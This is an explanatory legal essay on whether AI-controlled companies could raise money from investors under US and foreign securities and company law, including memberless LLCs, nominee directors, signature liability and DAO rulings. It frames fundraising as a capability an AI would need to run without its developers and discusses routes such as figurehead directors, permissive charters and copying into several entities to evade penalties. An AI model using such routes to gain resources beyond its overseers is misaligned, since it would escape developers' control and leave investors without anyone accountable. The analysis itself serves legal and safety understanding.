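# Securities law as a barrier to fundraising by AI-controlled companies

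## What does securities law require of anyone who raises money from investors?

Securities law governs the sale of investments. It determines who may sell shares, bonds and similar claims, what the seller must tell buyers beforehand, who may buy, and who has to pay if the seller's statements are false. In the United States, it is founded on the *Securities Act of 1933*, which a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces. The European Union and the offshore financial centres have their own securities laws. Legislators wrote most of these rules when only people, acting for themselves or through companies, could ask for money. An AI system can now write the pitch, answer investors' questions and decide how to spend the proceeds. An AI-fronted offering is a sale of investments in which an AI system makes the decisions that a founder or manager would normally make,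 whether or not the investors know it.

### Why outside money matters

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four capabilities an AI agent would need to copy itself and keep running without its developers, one of which is obtaining money or computing power. The obvious way to get money is to earn it by selling a product or service, but this is slow for a new business. The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), a proposal for new rules on token sales, describes the money that small firms generate from their own operations as "limited and unstable".

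Loans are a poor substitute for money from investors, because banks generally want collateral or a personal guarantee from the owners, and an AI system has no personal assets to pledge. In a 1995 study that the SEC cites, about 92 percent of small firms' debt to financial institutions was secured, and owners guaranteed about 52 percent of it.

Investors can provide money much faster than customers or banks can. Fortune (2026) reported that Runlayer, a startup whose software monitors companies' AI agents, raised $30 million seven months after its public launch, bringing its total to $42 million. Lyzr, which sells tools for building AI agents, closed a $14.5 million round in March 2026 that valued it at $250 million, according to Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). By July it was raising another $100 million at roughly twice that valuation. Both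 companies had human founders and were selling during a boom, so an average company could not count on raising similar sums, and an AI with no human representing it perhaps even less so. But very few young companies could earn that much in the same time.

### The register-or-exempt rule

A security is usually a claim on someone else's business that people buy in the hope of a return. Shares and interests in an investment fund are securities, and notes and bonds, which are promises to repay borrowed money, usually are too. The 1933 Act defines the term with a long list that includes notes, stock, options and fractional interests in oil wells. The list also includes the "investment contract", a catch-all for arrangements in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Legal arguments about whether digital tokens are securities mostly concern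 this category. A startup that sells shares is clearly selling securities.

Section 5 of the Act prohibits anyone from selling a security through the mails or in interstate commerce unless a registration statement is in effect. Registration means filing a full disclosure document with the SEC before selling to the public. Other sections, and the SEC's rules under them, contain exemptions that allow a sale without registration if the seller meets certain conditions. Every offer and every sale must therefore be either registered or exempt.

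The rule has no minimum size and, as Loev and Gillies point out in *What Constitutes a Security*, applies even to a private sale to one person. Its terms are also broad. An "offer" includes every attempt to sell a security for value and every solicitation of an offer to buy one, and "interstate commerce" includes communication about securities between states or with a foreign country. An AI system that emails a hundred strangers in several states to propose that they buy shares has therefore made a hundred offers before anyone pays. Someone who wilfully breaks the Act faces up to five years in prison.

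Section 5 applies to "persons", a term the U.S. Congress defined to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, trusts, unincorporated organisations and governments. An AI system by itself is not on the list, but the list does cover a company that an AI system runs and any human who helps with the sale.

### Disclosure instead of approval

SEC staff may examine a registration statement to check that it contains what the rules require, but the SEC does not evaluate the merits of an offering or decide whether the securities are a good investment. The Act is based on the idea that buyers can judge a risk for themselves once the seller has described it fully and truthfully.

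The SEC has no legal authority to bar a sale on its merits if the seller makes the proper disclosures. Open Textbooks' *Fundamental Mission* (2016) illustrates this with Petrogene Oil & Gas Associates, which in 1981 offered $274 million of partnership interests as a tax shelter and stated in its own filing that the offering involved "a high degree of risk". Fraudsters exploit the mistaken belief that the SEC judges the merits of offerings by claiming that it has approved theirs. The SEC warns that a filing on EDGAR, its electronic filing system, confers no special status on a company.

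Because securities law relies on disclosure, a company run by an AI does not have to persuade the SEC that the AI is a good manager. If the company says plainly that "an AI system runs this business and may run it badly," it has met the disclosure requirement on that point. But the system depends on there being someone to punish, because disclosure protects buyers only to the extent that someone has reason to fear the consequences of lying.

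### The main routes

A company can raise money from investors in the United States through a few routes. The limits below, except those for the offshore route, come from the SEC's *Offering Pathways* and *Exempt Offerings* (2024).

- In a registered offering, of which the initial public offering (IPO) is the best-known kind, a company may raise any amount from the general public, but it may not sell until its registration statement is effective.
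- Regulation A, sometimes called a "mini-IPO", allows public sales of up to $20 million or $75 million in 12 months, depending on the tier, after a lighter version of the same process.
- Rule 506 allows private placements of any size, mostly to accredited investors, meaning buyers whom the rules treat as able to look after themselves because of wealth, income or credentials.
- Regulation Crowdfunding allows a company to raise up to $5 million in 12 months from the public online, through a broker or funding portal that has registered with the SEC.
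- An offshore sale, made to buyers outside the United States under an SEC rule called Regulation S, needs no US registration if it meets that rule's conditions.

Smaller exemptions include Rule 504 (up to $10 million in 12 months) and the exemptions for sales within a single state. An exemption removes only the duty to register, so the rules against fraud still apply.

The cost of going public gives small companies a strong reason to use the exemptions. The SEC cites a survey that put the average initial compliance cost of an IPO at $5.2 million. Underwriters' fees typically take another four to seven percent of the proceeds. Staying public costs about $2 million a year.

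### Three test cases

"An AI raises money" can describe quite different situations, and the law treats them differently. It helps to keep three of them apart.

In the accountable-founder case, real founders use an AI to run the fundraising and answer for it themselves. This has already happened. Dina (2026), in *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*, reported that the company's agent answered questions from more than 130 investors, helped draft dozens of investment memos, and drew about $400 million in interest. The figures come from Lyzr, which sells agents and so has a commercial interest in promoting them. Dina described the round as on track, and two days later Chowdhry (2026) reported that it had closed, with human staff stepping in for the final stage. If the agent told an investor something untrue, the investor would know which company and which founders to sue.

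In the figurehead case, an AI controls a company through a human director or signatory who does as the AI says. Lawyers already call a director who acts on another's instructions a nominee director, but here the instructions come from software, which is new. *Algorithms as Legal Entities*, a law review article, imagines a firm whose single director acts at the behest of an algorithm, and argues that investors might well like it. One director costs less than a team of managers who each want a share of the profits, and the article contends that fraud by the management would become practically impossible if the algorithm's code were public. The cost argument seems right. The fraud argument fits a short program with fixed rules much better than it fits a modern AI model, whose conduct nobody can reliably predict by reading its code. Investors could still be persuaded by it, and the lower cost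 alone might be enough to attract them.

In the no-person case, an AI sells investments with no company or human behind the sale. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that AI agents have difficulty using ordinary banks because they have no natural-person identity, so such a seller would probably have to take payment in cryptocurrency. The nearest precedent is The DAO, an investment fund built on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Its investors voted on which projects to finance, and computer code replaced directors and officers. According to *Distributed Governance*, it raised more than $168 million. This is good evidence that investors will hand over large sums without managers to trust, but weaker evidence about AI, because The DAO's code only carried out the investors' votes and its human creators had pitched it to the public.

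### What a rule may presuppose

Whether a requirement hinders an AI depends on what the requirement assumes about the seller. These assumptions fall into three types, and a single rule may combine them.

Some securities rules require a legal person, which is an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Others require a natural person, meaning a human being. Still others require a person whom a court or regulator can find and punish. A company with a US bank account can meet this last requirement because a court can take its money, but a human using a false name in an unknown country can't, because no court can reach them.

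One condition of the crowdfunding exemption requires a legal person but not a human. Under section 4A(f) of the 1933 Act, the issuer (the person or entity whose securities are on sale) must exist under the laws of a US state or territory or the District of Columbia. A human inventor who sells shares of future profits without forming a company fails this condition, while a Delaware company would still meet it if an AI made every decision. Other crowdfunding rules do apply to the people in charge of the company.

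Section 27A protects certain companies that already report to the SEC from private lawsuits over their forecasts, though it excludes IPOs. An investor who sues such a company over a forecast must always prove that an executive officer made or approved it with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Even with that proof, the investor loses if the forecast was immaterial, or if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings. The U.S. Congress evidently assumed that the officer would be a human who could have such knowledge. If an AI wrote the forecast and the officer who approved it did not know it was false or misleading, the investor would seem unable to prove that anyone had the required knowledge. The assumption of a human officer might therefore protect an AI-controlled company here rather than hinder it.

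The prison term for wilful violations is one of the rules that require someone who can be punished. A court can fine a company, but it can imprison only a human who can be arrested.

### A company that wants $4 million

Suppose a software company run in practice by an AI wants to raise $4 million within two months. This is more plausible than it was a few years ago. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that the startup Skyfall planned to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, aiming to double its revenue. In November, Skyfall AI announced that it had bought three businesses and that its "AI CEO", Steve, was running them. Skyfall says a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions, so it is closer to the accountable-founder case than to the other two.

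An offering of $4 million is within the limits for crowdfunding, both tiers of Regulation A and Rule 504, and Rule 506 has no limit. But the average cost of compliance for a full IPO would exceed the $4 million raised. That average comes from 2011 and 2017 sources, and most companies that go public raise far more than $4 million, so a small issuer might pay less. Even half the average cost would use up about two thirds of the money.

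Who is behind the company matters more, and the crowdfunding condition on legal form is an example. A company that exists under the law of a US state meets that condition whether it has accountable founders or a figurehead. The no-person case fails the condition because there is no company, only the software business and the AI that operates it. Forming a company would fix that particular problem, provided that an AI can get control of one and that the company can then lawfully issue shares.

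## Can a company controlled by an AI issue securities at all?

Under US law only a "person" can issue securities, and the 1933 Act's list of persons does not include an AI system by itself. The U.S. Code (2010) introduces that list with "means" rather than "includes", and "means" normally makes a list complete. The only entry that an AI system alone might conceivably fit is "individual", which courts usually take to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held for this reason that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent.

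The definition of "issuer" depends on the definition of "person". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which mainly regulates trading after the first sale, defines an issuer as any person who issues or proposes to issue a security (text from Justia). The 1933 Act uses nearly the same words.

These definitions do not forbid an AI to sell securities, but a security is a claim on someone, and an AI by itself is not a legal person. LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that the law treats an algorithm as property, which cannot own things or bind anyone to a contract. People who bought "shares" from it would have no one to claim against. An AI that wants to issue securities therefore needs either an entity it can control or a human who will act for it. The federal definition does not require the entity to have any humans in it. Whether it needs them depends on the law of the place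 that chartered it, which in the United States is usually a state.

### The company without members

Most of the debate concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company makes decisions, and US statutes let the members choose almost any terms for it.

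Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw that this freedom might extend to software. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first described an LLC with no members at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the argument in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
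2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

After the fourth step, the software is still not a legal person, but the company is, and the agreement makes the software's outputs the company's decisions. The company remains subject to outside regulation, and the state can still try to dissolve it. Bayern adds that the software would probably need to be able to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

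If a memberless company raises money by selling a full membership interest, the buyer becomes a member and the company is no longer memberless. It could avoid this by selling notes, or a share of the profits without a vote. Bayern mentions such "nonmember beneficiaries", and North Carolina's LLC statute already distinguishes a member from an "economic interest owner". Investors do sometimes accept having no vote. LoPucki cites Snap, the social media company, which sold non-voting shares in its 2017 initial public offering, but Snap's buyers knew which humans held the votes.

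### Does the company survive its last member?

The first three steps are fairly routine. The fourth is contested because LLC statutes often specify what happens when the last member leaves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, which dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default time limit.

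Some of these provisions exist for "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. So legislators did consider companies without members, but for a much narrower purpose than Bayern's.

The most detailed criticism, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), relies partly on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an unincorporated organisation "of one or more persons", so on this view a company stops being an LLC once nobody is left in it. Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time with no members. Scherer also expects courts to reject software-run companies as absurd, whatever the statute's text permits.

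Bayern's reading of the text seems stronger, at least for New York. It is less clear whether a court would let an operating agreement extend the 180 days indefinitely, and Bayern's case rests on the statutes, not on a ruling that upheld such a company. LoPucki also finds the memberless reading questionable, but accepts another structure that Bayern proposed, in which two LLCs are each the other's only member, so that each has a member but neither has a human one. If that works, the dispute over the 90 days matters much less.

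Bayern also asks who would bring a challenge, and imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner. They have lost nothing, and it is hard to see what a court should order. Investors in a securities offering, by contrast, can lose money, and the 1933 Act lets buyers in an unlawful unregistered sale sue to get it back. But these investors might be the least likely to argue that the company does not exist, since a company that does not exist cannot repay them. That objection seems more likely to come from a regulator, or from an investor's lawyer before the investor pays. LoPucki notes that parties to major transactions customarily require a legal opinion that the company took every step needed to authorise the deal.

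If a court did find that the company had dissolved, the company would still exist while it wound up its affairs. Bayern points out that this can take years and that software could control the company in the meantime. This helps little with fundraising, because a company that is winding up exists to pay its debts and distribute whatever remains.

Bayern's broader reply is that requiring a human member would change little. One cooperative person could remain a member and do nothing, or the company could have 1,000 scattered members and an agreement that blocks any change unless 990 of them consent. These members would satisfy the statute but have no realistic way to interfere.

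Bayern concedes that a lone remaining founder makes the structure fragile, because that person could by default rewrite the agreement and take the company's gains. Investors would have reason to worry, since they would have to trust both the software and a human who is supposed to be inert. The inert member also brings the no-person test case close to the figurehead case. Because a court would then have a human to question, that member's presence may matter more to cheated investors than to Bayern's theory.

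### Corporations and their directors

Investors in US startups usually expect to buy shares in a corporation, often a Delaware one, and corporation law has stricter requirements for human involvement than LLC law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute, which requires directors to be natural persons. Bayern at first thought requirements like this made an autonomous corporation impossible.

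LoPucki disagrees, arguing that a corporation with a board must fill it with humans but need not have a board at all. Under Section 141(a), a board of directors manages the corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in its certificate of incorporation. To test this argument, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides that it has no board and is managed by an LLC. Delaware granted the charter and accepted payment with an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

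The experiment is good evidence that Delaware's filing office will not stop such a company. It is weaker evidence of what the courts would do, because accepting a filing does not establish that an unusual clause is valid. It also did not test a company without humans, since LoPucki formed this one and completed its report. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, takes the more conventional view that corporate managers must be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. It recommends keeping AI managers out of corporations because corporations have larger effects on society and the economy.

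Investors might require a board even if the law does not. LoPucki accepts that a company without one might find it difficult or impossible to sell shares in public markets, even setting aside who would sign the registration statement. An AI could still control a company with a conventional board by holding enough votes to elect the directors. LoPucki notes that prominent businesspeople sat on Facebook's board even though Mark Zuckerberg could remove any of them at will.

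Other countries generally ask for more human involvement. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions and, in each, looked for the common type of company most open to control by an algorithm. All eight required members or shareholders at formation, although these could themselves be companies, and none allowed a memberless company. The requirements for humans in management varied:

| Jurisdiction and type of company | Humans required in management (as of 2018) |
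|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None |
| United Kingdom company | One director |
| China LLC | One director and one supervisor |
| Germany GmbH | One director |
| Japan LLC | One representative |
| India LLP | Two designated partners |
| Switzerland LLC | One managing director |

The human that these laws require does not necessarily run the business. UK law requires at least one director to be a natural person, but LoPucki points out that directors that are themselves companies could outvote that person. In India, designated partners are responsible for the firm's filings and liable for its penalties, but they are not guaranteed a say in its business. LoPucki concludes that only Switzerland and China seem to want the human to exercise independent judgment. The other countries that require a human mostly want someone they can hold accountable,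 and a nominee director could formally meet that requirement.

### Why one permissive jurisdiction may be enough

A company can incorporate in one place and do business in another. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts elsewhere generally apply the law of the place of incorporation to questions about who runs the company. Bayern therefore argues that if a single US state accepts software-run companies, they could probably operate in the others.

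LoPucki adds a reason to expect that some jurisdiction will always allow algorithms to control companies. Governments compete to sell company charters, and fees and taxes from companies supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. LoPucki thinks bans on control by algorithms are unlikely and would achieve little, because companies would get their charters elsewhere and the legislature would lose the revenue.

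This has some support in how states have treated decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members coordinate through votes and computer code on a blockchain. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, observes that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely through code. Wyoming lets a DAO become an LLC if its founding document identifies it as a DAO. Under the original 2021 version of the law, the document could also declare the company to be algorithmically managed.

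Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic that has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold a membership interest. The obstacle is that LLC statutes generally define a member as a person. An AI could probably hold the interest through another company, but it would need that company first. In 2024 Wyoming added a second legal form for DAOs, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It would not suit a lone AI or investors who want a share of the profits.

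### When the group has no legal form

Some DAOs never register as a legal entity, and two federal rulings in California show how courts have dealt with them. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO over a blockchain trading platform. The agency delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. The court held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association and that this notice was sufficient. No one came to court to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542.

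*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) is more relevant here because it concerned the 1933 Act. An investor claimed that Lido, which runs a service on the Ethereum blockchain, had sold its tokens as unregistered securities. Lido argued that it was not a legal entity that could be sued. In a preliminary ruling based on the allegations, the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the alleged facts would make Lido a general partnership. Three investment firms that had bought tokens and allegedly helped run Lido could be partners, and so personally liable.

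A sale can therefore have an issuer even without a company. The 1933 Act's list of persons includes partnerships and unincorporated organisations, which people can form without filing anything. But both rulings depended on a group of humans. The Lido judge reasoned that the complaint described an entity that people ran rather than an autonomous program. A single AI selling tokens for itself would not be a partnership or an association, because each requires at least two persons.

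If an AI sold tokens that carried votes over the business, the buyers might become a partnership, and some of them might then be liable for the offering in which they had bought. Selling tokens without votes would avoid creating such a group, and the courts would have to look for whoever had deployed the AI. The SEC's 2026 token proposal also has to deal with issuers that have no legal entity.

### State laws against AI personhood

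Many legislatures have begun to legislate about AI and personhood, although LoPucki expected them to leave AI-controlled companies alone. It is less clear that their laws affect such companies. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

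*News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a law excluding AI from legal personhood, but The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported a similar proposal, which would also prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

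Laws that only deny AI systems personhood would change little here, because Bayern's argument requires only the company to be a legal person. For example, a bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature excludes AI systems from its definition of "person" but includes any entity that state law recognises as a person.

Another clause of the Ohio bill goes further and would prohibit AI systems from serving as officers or directors. A Missouri House bill would bar an AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity. Didonna (2026) reported in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that the Missouri Senate's version would also stop AI systems from owning property.

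The words "similar role" might cover software that an operating agreement puts in charge without a title. They seem less likely to cover a human director who follows an AI's instructions, because the human holds the office. Companies could also still own things on the AI's behalf despite the ban on ownership. None of these states dominates the market for charters as Delaware does. A Missouri ban would bind companies formed in Missouri, but under the internal affairs doctrine it would probably not determine who may run a Delaware company that sells shares in Missouri. These bills do little to weaken LoPucki's claim about competition, but a ban in Delaware would be a much harder test.

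### Proposals for companies that AIs may run

Some scholars would rather give AI-run companies a legal form than try to ban them. The European Parliament had already suggested a special status for "electronic persons" in 2017. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that AIs would run and identifiable humans would have to own.

The A-corp is meant to solve two identification problems. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, so that the agent that did wrong can be penalized. Telling agents apart is difficult because AIs can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and a single task may involve many copies with the same or conflicting goals.

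The human owner of an A-corp would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. No action would count as the A-corp's without the certificate. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could then trace its acts to the owner, which provides thin identity.

Thick identity would emerge more slowly from incentives. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own, and A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with resources to lose, and would take care to avoid liability.

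An A-corp would be a much simpler issuer than a memberless LLC. If a legislature created the form, the company would have legal personality, and nobody would have to argue about whether it had dissolved. With one or two active owners, it would resemble the accountable-founder case. But selling shares would weaken the link to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, and an A-corp with 5,000 small shareholders might have no owner who could have averted it. A law on A-corps that sell shares would probably have to require that a named human stay responsible after the sale.

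The incentive argument also assumes that the AI wants to keep the company going. An AI that needed money only once, and could move it out of the A-corp quickly, would lose little if a court later seized what was left. LoPucki raises the related problem that an algorithm can copy itself into several entities in different jurisdictions, so a penalty against one leaves the others untouched. The A-corp would reduce this risk only if AIs had no easy way to hold resources outside it. Arbel and colleagues themselves think the law would have to require the form, because voluntary adoption would not be enough.

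## Who must sign an offering document, and what do they risk?

Even if state law lets a company exist with few or no humans in it, the company needs human signatures before it can sell securities to the general public. Section 6(a) of the 1933 Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *15 USC 77f*, requires the following to sign a registration statement:

- the issuer itself
- its chief executive, or each of them if several people share the role
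- its chief financial officer
- its controller or other head of accounting
- a majority of its board of directors, or of the people who perform similar functions

A foreign issuer also needs the signature of an authorised representative in the United States.

One person can hold several of these positions and sign for each, so a small company might have only one human signer. If the issuer has no board, a majority of the "persons or board having the power of management" sign instead. This would cover LoPucki's boardless corporation, and the LLC that managed it could presumably sign, because companies are persons under the 1933 Act.

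Section 6(a) does not expressly require an officer to be human. That requirement comes mostly from other rules, on signatures and company filings. A proposal in Delaware might make it easier for an AI to act as the issuer. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) described a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits under a regulator's supervision. The entity would still need one human, according to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026). That human would probably have to sign as the officer.

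### What a signature does

A company that signs an offering document becomes liable to buyers for any important falsehood in it, and each officer who signs becomes personally liable too. Everyone who is a director at the time of filing is liable whether or not they sign. Signing therefore matters most for someone like the financial controller, who is often not a director and may be liable only because they signed.

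Signing can also affect where investors may sue. Two outside directors argued in federal court that they had taken no part in a sale of shares because they had only signed the registration statement and the prospectus (the part of the statement that goes to investors). A 1973 *Opinion and Order* held that a director who signed had participated in the sale, for the purpose of deciding which court could hear the case.

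### Liability without intent

The main risk for signers is section 11 of the Act, *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code. A buyer can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. A buyer can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required, or one that investors needed for the rest not to mislead them. The possible defendants are:

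- everyone who signed
- every director, and anyone who agreed to appear in the document as a future director
- accountants and other experts, for the parts they certified
- the underwriters, the firms that sell the securities to the public for the issuer

The buyer does not have to prove that anyone lied or was careless. Buyers usually don't have to prove that they relied on the registration statement either. They do if they bought after the issuer had published an earnings statement covering at least 12 months from the effective date, but even then they need not have read the registration statement. A buyer who knew the truth at the time of purchase cannot recover.

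Section 11 is easier to apply to a document written by an AI system than the rule on forecasts in section 27A is, because it does not require a court to decide what the system knew or intended. If an AI invents a sales figure, the company is liable just as it would be if an employee had mistyped it.

A company cannot avoid this liability by having investors agree not to sue, because section 14 makes such waivers void. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood or should have discovered it, and in any case within three years of when the issuer first offered the security to the public.

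### How a court measures the loss

To calculate damages, the court starts with the price the buyer paid, up to the public offering price, and subtracts what the security was worth when the buyer sued. If the buyer sold it before suing, the court subtracts the sale price instead. If the buyer sells during the lawsuit, the court uses the sale price only if that makes the damages smaller.

Suppose the company that wanted $4 million sells 400,000 shares at $10 each in a registered offering. Investors then learn that its largest customer contract did not exist, and they sue when the shares are worth $4 each.

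- A buyer who paid $10 and still holds the shares can claim $6 a share.
- A buyer who paid $10 and sold at $7 before suing can claim $3 a share.
- A buyer who paid $12 on the stock market and still holds the shares can claim $6 a share, since the calculation starts from the $10 offering price.

If every buyer paid at least $10 and still holds the shares, the total is 400,000 × $6, or $2.4 million. Defendants can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If they prove that a general drop in software shares caused $2 of it, the total becomes $1.6 million. The total cannot exceed the $4 million offering price.

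Buyers can generally collect the whole amount from any one defendant, who can then seek contributions from the others. But outside directors generally owe only a share that reflects their own responsibility, unless they knowingly broke the law. An underwriter normally owes no more than the total price of the securities it underwrote.

### The due diligence defence

Everyone except the issuer can escape liability by proving due diligence. For statements that no expert certified, defendants must show that they investigated reasonably and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statements were true and complete. For statements that another expert certified, such as audited accounts, defendants do not have to investigate. They must show only that they had no reasonable ground to doubt the statements, and did not doubt them. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing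 their own property.

The leading case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys, and in May 1961 it sold bonds that buyers could convert into shares. It filed for bankruptcy protection in October 1962, and more than sixty bondholders sued. Judge McLean found that the prospectus had put the company's backlog of orders at $6.9 million when the correct figure was $2.4 million. He also found that it had failed to disclose $386,615 in unpaid loans from officers and how the company would use about $1.16 million of the proceeds.

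The company, its nine directors and its controller had all signed. None of the human signers established the defence for the unaudited parts of the document, although they had behaved very differently:

- Vitolo and Pugliese, the founders, had little education, and the prospectus would have been hard for them to read. McLean held that a signing director's liability "does not depend upon whether or not he read it" or understood it. The two also knew about the company's money troubles.
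- Trilling, the controller, was a minor figure who supplied information when asked and assumed that others would get the rest right.
- Auslander, a bank chairman, had been a director for about a month. He signed a loose signature page without knowing that it belonged to a registration statement, and later signed another after the company's officers assured him that everything was in order.
- Grant, the lawyer who drafted the document, honestly believed it. But he had accepted the officers' word on matters he could easily have checked, and had never asked to see the contracts behind the backlog figure.

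Auslander and Grant could rely on the auditors for the 1960 accounts. Trilling could not, because he knew the company's books.

Some defendants argued that the lawyers were experts too, which would have let others accept the whole document without investigating it. McLean rejected this and treated only the auditors as experts. An AI that drafted a prospectus would have an even weaker claim to be an expert, since section 11 reserves that role for people whose profession gives authority to what they say. A director who trusted the AI's draft would still have to investigate it.

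AI could still make the investigation much easier. McLean wrote that the way to prevent mistakes is to test what people say against the original written records, and software can quickly compare a prospectus with hundreds of contracts. A director who had a separate AI system do this, and who personally checked a sample of the results against bank records, would have done considerably more than Grant did, and a court might well accept that. It seems much less likely to excuse a director who relied on the AI running the company to confirm that everything was correct, because Auslander relied on similar assurances and lost.

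### When directors pay from their own pockets

Section 11 makes directors personally liable, but they rarely pay with their own money. According to *Outside Directors’ Liability*, an article by Stanford researchers, the company or its insurers almost always cover the damages and legal costs. The researchers found only one shareholder suit before the collapses of Enron and WorldCom in which outside directors paid towards a settlement themselves.

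After the telecommunications company WorldCom failed, investors who had bought its bonds sued its former directors. In January 2005 ten of the directors agreed to pay $18 million of their own money as part of a $54 million settlement. CFO magazine reported that the $18 million was about 20 percent of their combined net worth, excluding their main homes, retirement accounts and some assets they held with their spouses. The deal collapsed within weeks. According to JURIST's *WorldCom director restitution agreement breaks down* (2005), the judge had ruled that the court would not reduce any jury award to reflect what the defendants could afford, which conflicted with a key term of the agreement.

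In March, eleven former directors reached a new settlement. They paid $20.25 million themselves and insurers covered the other $35 million, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *WorldCom D&O claim settlement*. The lead plaintiff was a New York State pension fund. *CFO* reported that the negotiators had insisted throughout on personal payments.

A director of an ordinary company thus runs a small risk of a very large loss. A human who signs for an AI might run a larger risk, because an insurer that learned an AI was making the decisions might charge more or refuse to cover the company. The company's own promise to cover the loss would be worth little, because the SEC considers a promise to pay a director's liabilities under the 1933 Act to be against public policy and unenforceable.

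### The person behind the signer

Under section 15 of the Act, anyone who controls a person liable under section 11, whether through shares, agency or some other arrangement, is liable to buyers to the same extent as that person. The controller has a defence if it did not know the facts behind the liability and had no reasonable ground to believe they existed.

Buyers can sue an ordinary nominee director and also whoever gives the director instructions. If the instructions come from an AI, which buyers cannot sue, they would have to look for a human or company behind it, such as its developer or the business that deployed it.

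SEC rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A developer who can rewrite the AI's instructions or shut it down arguably has this power, even if they never use it. But a developer who set the AI running and then ignored it could argue that they knew nothing about the false statement. A court might reply that leaving an AI in charge of a securities offering was a reason to expect errors, though expecting errors in general differs from having grounds to believe in a particular one. If nobody controls the AI, section 15 gives buyers no one else to sue.

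### Certifying the company's reports

Once a registration statement takes effect, the company has to file annual and quarterly reports. The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the principal executive and financial officers to certify each report in two ways.

Under section 302, each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also state that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, which are the procedures that bring important information to their attention, and that they have evaluated those controls. Section 906 adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits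 are twenty years and $5 million.

These duties are among the clearest that an AI could not take over, because they carry prison terms. But they have a limited effect on fundraising, because they apply to reports that come after the sale. An AI raising money only once could have it before any officer certified a report.

### Signing electronically

The signatures in a registration statement are typed, so the SEC requires separate proof that the signers agreed to them. Under Rule 302(b) of Regulation S-T, the SEC's rules for electronic filing, each signer must also sign an authentication document by the time of filing. The company must keep this document for five years and give the SEC a copy on request, as the SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Rule 302(b) of Regulation S-T* explains.

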